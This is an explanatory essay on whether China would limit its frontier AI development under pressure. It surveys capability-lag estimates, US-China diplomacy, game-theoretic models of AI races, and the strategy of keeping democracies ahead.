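# Would China hold back from frontier AI under international pressure? The race between autocratic and democratic developers

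## The objection that other countries will not stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces their successors. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Some researchers want governments to limit or slow this work, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading American developers joined them. The usual objection is that if one state restrains its own developers, a rival outside the agreement, in most versions China, will carry on and gain the advantage.

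President Donald Trump raised this objection on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for "pacing", which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei shares part of this worry, and wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. A lead is the number of months by which one side reaches a given level of capability before the other. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

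### Four claims in one

The objection combines four claims, which need separate evidence:

1. China can reach the frontier.
2. China wants to reach it.
3. No pressure or offer would change China's course.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing.

Qian doubts that the resources often cited as evidence of China's ability count for much at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of little use without advanced chips, which China lacks. Chips are the main ingredient of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Talent has not returned to China in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

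The objection also assumes that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, disputes this. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If that is roughly right, an American slowdown would slow China too, at least until China caught up and had nobody left to follow. The estimate is uncertain because it combines past trends in compute with scarce evidence on how much distillation helps.

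China's intent is harder to establish. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy while American companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. Others in Washington suspect that China has a hidden AGI programme.

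The claim that nothing would change China's course is the most sweeping of the four, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it as worded. But a counterexample on a small matter would be weak evidence about a large one. Chinese distrust of American motives is a real obstacle. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who believe that both American supporters and American opponents of a slowdown want to contain China.

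The last claim is a comparison, but people who make it often describe only one side. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents, in Chinese, a report on the dangers of advanced Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The dangers include help with military planning and cyberattacks, and foreign dependence on cheap Chinese models. According to the report, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 38.6 per cent on a test of virology skills on which humans averaged 22.6 per cent. These are reasons to fear Chinese AI, but they do not settle whether a Chinese lead is worse than two countries hurrying to build systems that neither can control.

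The strength of this objection depends largely on the effects of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors and so may speed up progress. Even a short Chinese lead could be decisive if the first country to reach this stage gains a permanent advantage, but it would matter far less if the gains spread to other countries within months. If the developers lose control of such a system, it may hardly matter which country built it.

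The objection justifies refusing every slowdown only if all four claims are true. Someone who thought each claim 80 per cent likely and independent of the others would put the chance that all four are true at only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). A defender can fairly reply that a 41 per cent chance of Chinese dominance is enough to act on, but a critic can say the same of a modest chance of catastrophe from racing.

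### Who builds frontier AI, and who could stop it

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as Chinese developers whose models have challenged American rivals.

All of these are companies, so a state that agrees to hold back has to make its companies comply. In the United States a company can stop by itself. According to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's light approach to AI regulation, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop pretending they needed permission. Acting together is harder, so Amodei and other executives have asked for an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate on safety. A binding general order to stop would most likely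 need an act of Congress. The White House reviews certain frontier models for cyber risk, but the scheme is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

China has no comprehensive AI law either, though it has rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a broader law. Because China is a one-party state, its government hardly needs a new law to stop a company, but it is harder to know whether it would want to.

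Timing also matters because many Chinese developers publish their models' trained parameters (open weights), so anyone can download, run and alter the models. A developer that keeps the parameters private can withdraw its model or cut off a user, but once parameters are published, no government can recall the copies.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has made the most direct comparison of American and Chinese models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch measures how long before each Chinese model's release an American model had reached the same level. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American.

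Several newer figures compare open models with closed ones, and readers often mistake this for a comparison of China with the United States. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, against 159.4 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro. But an open-closed comparison leaves out China's closed models and would group American open models with Chinese ones.

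In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on short tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released just under seven months earlier on the longer attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had shrunk. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by 16 October the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

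The newest figures on general capability conflict. On 27 November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies make distillation harder. It also cites Epoch's October result as a gap in general intelligence, although Epoch measured only cyber skills. About a month earlier, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis which found that the gap had narrowed. On LiveBench, another benchmark, DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Stanford University's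 AI Index for 2026 put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026).

When two models both answer most of a test correctly, the better one has little room to score higher, so a difference of 3 per cent may hide many months of work. On the Artificial Analysis index, which has harder components, the Chinese model scored 28 per cent lower. For judging a slowdown, the gap in months is more useful than the gap in scores, because a state that slows down gives up time.

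Estimates of the lag in months tend to understate the American lead. Researchers count from public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that figure is a personal estimate. The apparent gap also changes with individual releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. A lag of six to nine months is a reasonable estimate from the evidence at the end of 2026. China is still behind, but the lag is short enough that the claim about ability deserves to be taken seriously.

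### Degrees of holding back

"Holding back" covers any deliberate limit that a state puts on its frontier AI work, and the limits differ greatly in what they ask.

The mildest is to report accidents. After their summit in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents, which VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, describes along with the work still to be done. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on what is serious enough to pass on. (The American side calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and uses that term for AI in general. Elsewhere superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.)

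A state can also ban one dangerous use. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Required testing before release is a greater burden on companies because it delays sales, but they can keep building stronger models in the meantime. Speed limits slow the research itself, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research, and the strictest option is a full halt.

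A government can accept some limits on AI and refuse others. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government adviser Gao Wen rejected American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, saying "Development is paramount". Yet Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals, and another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted mandatory incident reporting, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Trump also agreed to the incident channel after dismissing a slowdown. The objection that China will not stop may therefore apply to a halt but not to several lesser limits.

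### Ways to influence a state

Other countries can try to deny a state what it needs to build a technology. In AI, they do this mainly through export controls, which forbid selling certain goods or services abroad or require a government licence for it. These controls apply mostly to AI chips and the machines that make them. Denial does not require the state's consent, but it does not reduce the state's desire to build, and it encourages domestic substitutes. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

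Punishment, such as sanctions, is meant to make a state less willing to pursue a forbidden activity by imposing losses if it does. It works only if others can detect the activity and the state believes the punishment will end once it complies. An offer gives the state something in return for complying, perhaps trade, technology or an equal limit on its rival. American officials worry about offering too much, since a country may ask for concessions in exchange for giving up a race it was already losing.

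Shared standards work more slowly. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI diplomacy, cites the ozone treaties as a precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a place to compare data, but set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Within weeks scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, and two years later governments turned the framework into the binding Montreal Protocol. One weakness of the comparison is that no government in 1985 thought ozone-depleting chemicals would decide who led the world.

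These methods can also interfere with each other. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese side soon turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. A government denied chips has reason to distrust the next proposal for restraint.

### Four questions for every case

Whether a state holds back depends on the bargain it is offered, so the same four questions apply to each case below. What did others ask the state to give up? What would it have lost by doing so? What pressure or inducements did they use? Could they see whether it complied? The last question is about verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

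In their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, the United States and China agreed to give up a single use of AI. Neither had much reason to want it, so they lost little by agreeing. They reached the understanding through talks, with no known threat or payment. Checking compliance would be very hard, since neither country will open its nuclear command system to the other. A limit on training frontier models would require a large sacrifice, and a promise that nobody could check would be worth much less.

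## A race between two countries, worked through as a game

The claim that nothing would change China's course is partly a claim that China would be better off racing whatever others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that is true. Researchers have built several models of an AI race between states. They agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe can stop the race.

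### A worked example

Suppose two countries each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards a much more powerful AI or to hold back. Each values winning at +10 and losing at −10. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the system, takes 100 from each of them, whoever caused it. If both hold back, nothing changes and both get 0. Catastrophe has probability q if one country races and a higher probability p if both do, because each presses the other to skip tests. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

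The average result of each choice (its expected value) is then:

- Racing alone: 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q
- Holding back while the other races: −10(1 − q) − 100q = −10 − 90q
- Both racing: −100p, because the equal chances of +10 and −10 cancel out

The table gives the results for three levels of risk.

| | q | p | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Both holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
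| Low risk | 0.05 | 0.10 | +4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | 0 |
| Medium risk | 0.15 | 0.20 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.15 | 0.30 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | 0 |

At low risk, a country whose rival holds back gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets −10 by racing and −14.5 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever the other does, and both get −10 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say China will not stop usually have something like it in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls it a central tenet of the case for racing and rejects it, partly on the grounds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

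At medium risk, neither country wants to race alone, because that now gives −6.5. But a country that expects its rival to race still prefers to race too, because racing then gives −20 and holding back gives −23.5. Each holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes this a trust game, also known as a stag hunt. Compared with racing, holding back leaves a country 6.5 better off if its rival also holds back and 3.5 worse off if the rival races, so it is the better choice when the rival is more than 35 per cent likely to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real race is of this type, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it also makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

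When the risk is high, neither country needs trust or a treaty to hold back. Each does so even if it is certain that the other will race, because racing too would double the chance of catastrophe and lower its own result from −23.5 to −30.

Racing alone is worthwhile only while q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives the general rule that this threshold equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. His claim would be correct only if catastrophe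 were no worse than winning is good.

This rule does not include the cost of losing, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make trust harder. If losing cost 50 instead of 10 in the medium-risk case, each country would need to be 77 per cent sure that the other would hold back, up from 35 per cent.

### When the two sides believe different things

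The two countries may judge the dangers of the same technology differently. Suppose the leader believes the high-risk numbers and the follower believes the low-risk ones. Then the leader holds back and the follower races, whatever the other does. By their own estimates, the leader gets −23.5 and the follower gets +4.5. If they swapped beliefs, the follower would hold back and the leader would race, even though their chips and researchers had not changed. Beliefs about catastrophe, as well as relative strength, can therefore decide the outcome. Convincing evidence of danger might influence a government as much as a sanction would.

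Sanctions can change the game as well. In the low-risk case, a penalty of 5 on a country that races alone would lower its result from +4.5 to −0.5, just below the 0 it gets if both hold back. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, but a fragile one, because each country would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that the other would too. The required confidence is 4.5 divided by the penalty, so a penalty of 10 would lower it to 45 per cent. A reward of 5 to each country when both hold back would have the same effect as the penalty of 5. If outsiders could impose that penalty on every racer, even when both race, each country would hold back whatever the other did, since holding back against a racer would give it −14.5 and racing would give it −15. But few outsiders could punish the United States and China at once.

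### Rivals, hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

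A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams cut safety until the two effects balance, so more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skipping precautions then matters less relative to skill.

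Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams nearly always makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. A race between just the United States and China is therefore relatively favourable, but the number of teams grows if their companies act independently or other states join.

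The race is always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everyone knows, the strongest team sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and so a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more information in that case. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they learn that the gap in their capabilities is wide, and harder when they learn that it is narrow.

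The information in these models is about how capable a rival is, not whether it is complying with an agreement, so this is not in itself an argument against inspections. However, an inspection to confirm that a rival has stopped could also reveal how close behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

### A model in which states may choose a moratorium

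In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so the model leaves out a common reason for wanting to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

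Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities describe their situation:

- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the follower, which combines such things as compute, research progress and economic size.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all).
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
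- σ, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C in a catastrophe. A pausing state takes full precautions (s = 1). A racing state has s = 0.85, so its AI causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if it wins. The expected result for state i against state j is:

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C]

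If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. For example, if two states are equally strong and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Each state has two thresholds. Let ℓ be its chance of losing when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause if its rival pauses when

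C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))ℓ/(1 − s) − 1

and it prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)ℓ/(1 − s) − 1.

The thresholds divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both countries to race, and in Safe Harmony, it is for both to pause. In Trust, either outcome is stable, as in the medium-risk example above. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, as in the example with unequal beliefs, but here the cause is unequal strength.

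The equations give the following boundaries for C:

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Between the two values | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | Trust | 8.9 |
| Same, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | Trust | 5.9 |
| Same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | Trust | 2.2 |
| Same, but the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2 | 1.4 | Subversion | 3.6 |

Two equal states move towards restraint when catastrophe looks worse, when winning matters less, or when they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. The effect of a gap in strength depends on C. At C = 2, equal states could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the follower races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. At C = 5 the gap helps, because both states pause without the trust that equal states would need.

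In this game, one state eventually builds a safe superintelligence even if both pause, and the stronger state is more likely to do so. A follower that agrees to pause under these conditions accepts a 12 per cent chance of winning. If Chinese officials expect a pause to work this way, their suspicion of American proposals is understandable, and a better offer would have to give the loser a larger share.

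Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, applied the model to Amodei's proposal. He calls the proposal a case of Subversion because it assumes that China will not stop and relies on export controls. According to Sinha, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it loses its chips. The equations support him, since a wider gap raises the harm the follower must expect from catastrophe before it would pause, up to about 4.2 with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. But a wider gap also makes the follower's racing less dangerous. At Δ = 0.5, a racing follower has only a 3 per cent chance of beating a pausing leader, so controls could reduce the harm from a race without getting anyone to stop racing.

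However, a lagging state does not always gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a follower with limited capability, or only moderate hostility to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Roussel and colleagues. Tan argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. A state that waits will suffer the same catastrophe if its rival's AI fails, so the loss cancels out when comparing deploying with waiting. The same is true in the worked example if a second racer adds no danger (p = q). Against a racing rival, racing is then better than holding back by 10(1 − q), whether the loss from catastrophe is 100 or a million.

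In Tan's model, a state deploys its AI once the AI's value reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deployment, S is the loser's share of the benefits and π is the probability that the AI is safe. This threshold does not depend on the cost of a catastrophe. States therefore deploy in some cases where they expect a net loss, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", and this range grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

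In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American think tank RAND also assume that the danger is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, but they find that restraint can be stable. They compare the shared harm c with (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the benefits of coming first and second, and x is the chance that a slower country still comes first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller, and in a trust game (which the paper calls a coordination game) if c is larger.

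Tan explains the difference by timing. The RAND model describes countries that have not yet started racing, while Tan assumes that the rival accelerates. That assumption rules out the rival holding back too, which is what an agreement is meant to make possible. Tan's result is best read as a warning about the last stage of a race, when neither side can believe the other will wait. The result also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful if competition makes both sides careless.

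Tan also argues that, at any stage, a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to win the race. The value of that extra reason is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in risk between the two systems. If the loss is 100 and a government puts the risk at 10 per cent for its own system and 25 per cent for its rival's, the extra reason is worth 15, more than the prize of 10 for winning. Fear of catastrophe therefore encourages restraint only if a government also fears its own developers' systems. Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. As the loser's share approaches half, the reason to deploy first disappears.

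### How far to trust the models

All the numbers are assumptions, and changing some of them changes the result. If the worked example counted catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a lone racer would lose on average once the risk passed about 1 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say readers should look only at the order of the payoffs in such models, but a change in the assumed risk can reverse that order.

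Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as permanent loss of control. That suggests a typical answer nearer 10 per cent than 15. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, and the smaller gain in speed that goes with it in the model, equal states would both race up to C = 2.9 instead of 1.6.

The models also treat each state as one actor. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that decisions come from many people with their own aims, and give the example of an American party that wants to win the next presidential election. Such a party may care more about losing a lead this year than about a catastrophe ten years from now. They argue that a more detailed model would be harder to understand and would apply to fewer cases. Armstrong and colleagues also say their simple model is enough for useful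 insights.

The choice between racing and pausing leaves out a third option, pacing. Roussel and colleagues suspect that adding it would reveal a "Goldilocks-zone" where pacing is rational, but only under very specific conditions.

Real governments also decide repeatedly, so they can answer a breach by speeding up themselves. Abraham and colleagues modelled this as a game that ends when somebody builds AGI, so a threat to retaliate in the next round is worthless if AGI arrives first. In one version, each country keeps to a single pace throughout. Suppose a country would gain 10, after counting the danger, by being the only one to speed up in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent in each round, the steady pace has to yield only 1.1 more per round in ordinary benefits to keep the country from speeding up. At a 50 per cent chance, it has to yield 10 more. Restraint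 is therefore easier to sustain early, when AGI is less likely to arrive in any given round, but convincing evidence of danger may not appear until later.

Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any arms-control agreement on superintelligence very unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. The post responds that a trust game needs assurance more than enforcement, so the remaining problem is the technical one of verification. Abraham and colleagues also make cooperation depend on verification.

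The models are least helpful on differing beliefs about the risks, which matter most for the question of China. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike and leave differing perceptions to later work. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective quantity, but expect that unequal beliefs would change the result. They argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, citing open letters by researchers, polls of Americans, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the safety institutes that followed. Little of this evidence bears on how China's leaders rate the risk. The LessWrong post adds that Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, but its author, who claims no expertise on China, is unsure what to make of the remark.

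## The strategy of keeping democracies ahead

In some of these models, the follower races even when the leader holds back. Supporters of a democratic lead respond by trying to get the leader so far ahead that the follower cannot win. They want the United States and its allies to build the most powerful AI first and then set the terms on which other countries, including China, can share it. Some accept that AI development may have to slow down at a critical stage, but think only a side with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken.

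### Who proposed it

In his book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for keeping democracies ahead. One essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that free countries might not survive losing the race to an authoritarian state.

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave the idea its best-known form. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and scale up quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Its worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated, and would eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes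 this passage in *The Hopium Wars*, his attack on what Amodei calls the "entente" strategy. Two months after Amodei's essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) also urged the United States, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

The Trump administration adopted part of this programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. The plan's stated goal was American dominance, whereas Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies. The plan proposed exporting American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance.

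Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which described what autocrats could do with AI. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out terms for the coalition. His proposal for pacing followed in September.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the administration's relations with China on AI, has argued most bluntly for staying ahead of China. In a speech on 23 June 2026, he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He told a House committee that it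 matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). At the same hearing he called for more open models. That is hard to reconcile with denying China the technology, because Chinese developers can also download American open weights.

Some of these people stand to gain if governments accept their argument. Anthropic has a $200 million Pentagon contract, and critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his forecasts when he published them. These interests are a reason to examine the premises closely, but they do not show that the premises are false.

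### What an autocracy could do with a lead

Today's dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit by giving dictators four tools. Swarms of armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow citizens around at home. Surveillance systems could read most of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI that had known someone for years could use personalised propaganda to change what that person believes. An AI strategist could plan how to use all of these together. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic police force obedient to one leader would end the risk of coups and revolts, which have brought down many past dictatorships.

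The argument about power over other countries depends on how quickly AI would speed up military progress. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would recreate the Gulf War gap. Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War. China's present lag of six to nine months would equal roughly five to eight years of ordinary progress, which would be a serious handicap in a war but much smaller than Iraq's. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months could be decisive if AI improved itself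 very quickly.

Amodei argues that the same power would be worse in Beijing's hands than in Washington's because of China's record. Its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI in the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. Aschenbrenner relies less on the claim that democracies have better values. He says he does not know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because it allows a society to discover and correct its mistakes. The same argument counts against a permanent American-led order, which might be equally hard to correct. Aschenbrenner also admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend, and that they might behave responsibly abroad.

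### Why the lead might last

Amodei fears that recursive self-improvement could widen a lead in AI, whereas a lead in most technologies fades as others catch up. The gap in ability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose that, on some measure, AI ability doubles every eight months. A follower eight months behind then has half the leader's ability. If recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time to two months, a follower still eight months behind has one-sixteenth of the leader's ability.

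This does not make the lead permanent, because the follower will reach the same stage eight months later and its progress will speed up too. For the lead to last, the leader must either improve faster than the follower can copy it or use those eight months to stop the follower, for example by disabling its data centres or weapons. A permanent lead is easier to imagine inside an autocracy, where the ruler only needs to stay ahead of citizens who have no powerful AI.

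Amodei warns that a balance of power between several countries with advanced AI could still leave each autocracy free to repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If so, keeping democracies ahead would not be enough to prevent this repression. Democracies would also have to keep advanced AI away from autocracies or change how autocracies use it.

### How a lead would bring China to terms

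Aschenbrenner bases his distrust of treaties on a comparison with the Cold War. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, either side could win through a secret project, and fear of that would be enough to make both race.

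Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical stage. Once China saw that it would lose, the United States would offer a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He cites the nuclear order as a precedent, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons.

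Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition whose members would share chips, chipmaking machines, and AI-enabled medicine and intelligence, and would defend one another. The coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Chip controls are the main tool for making it unattractive to stay outside the coalition.

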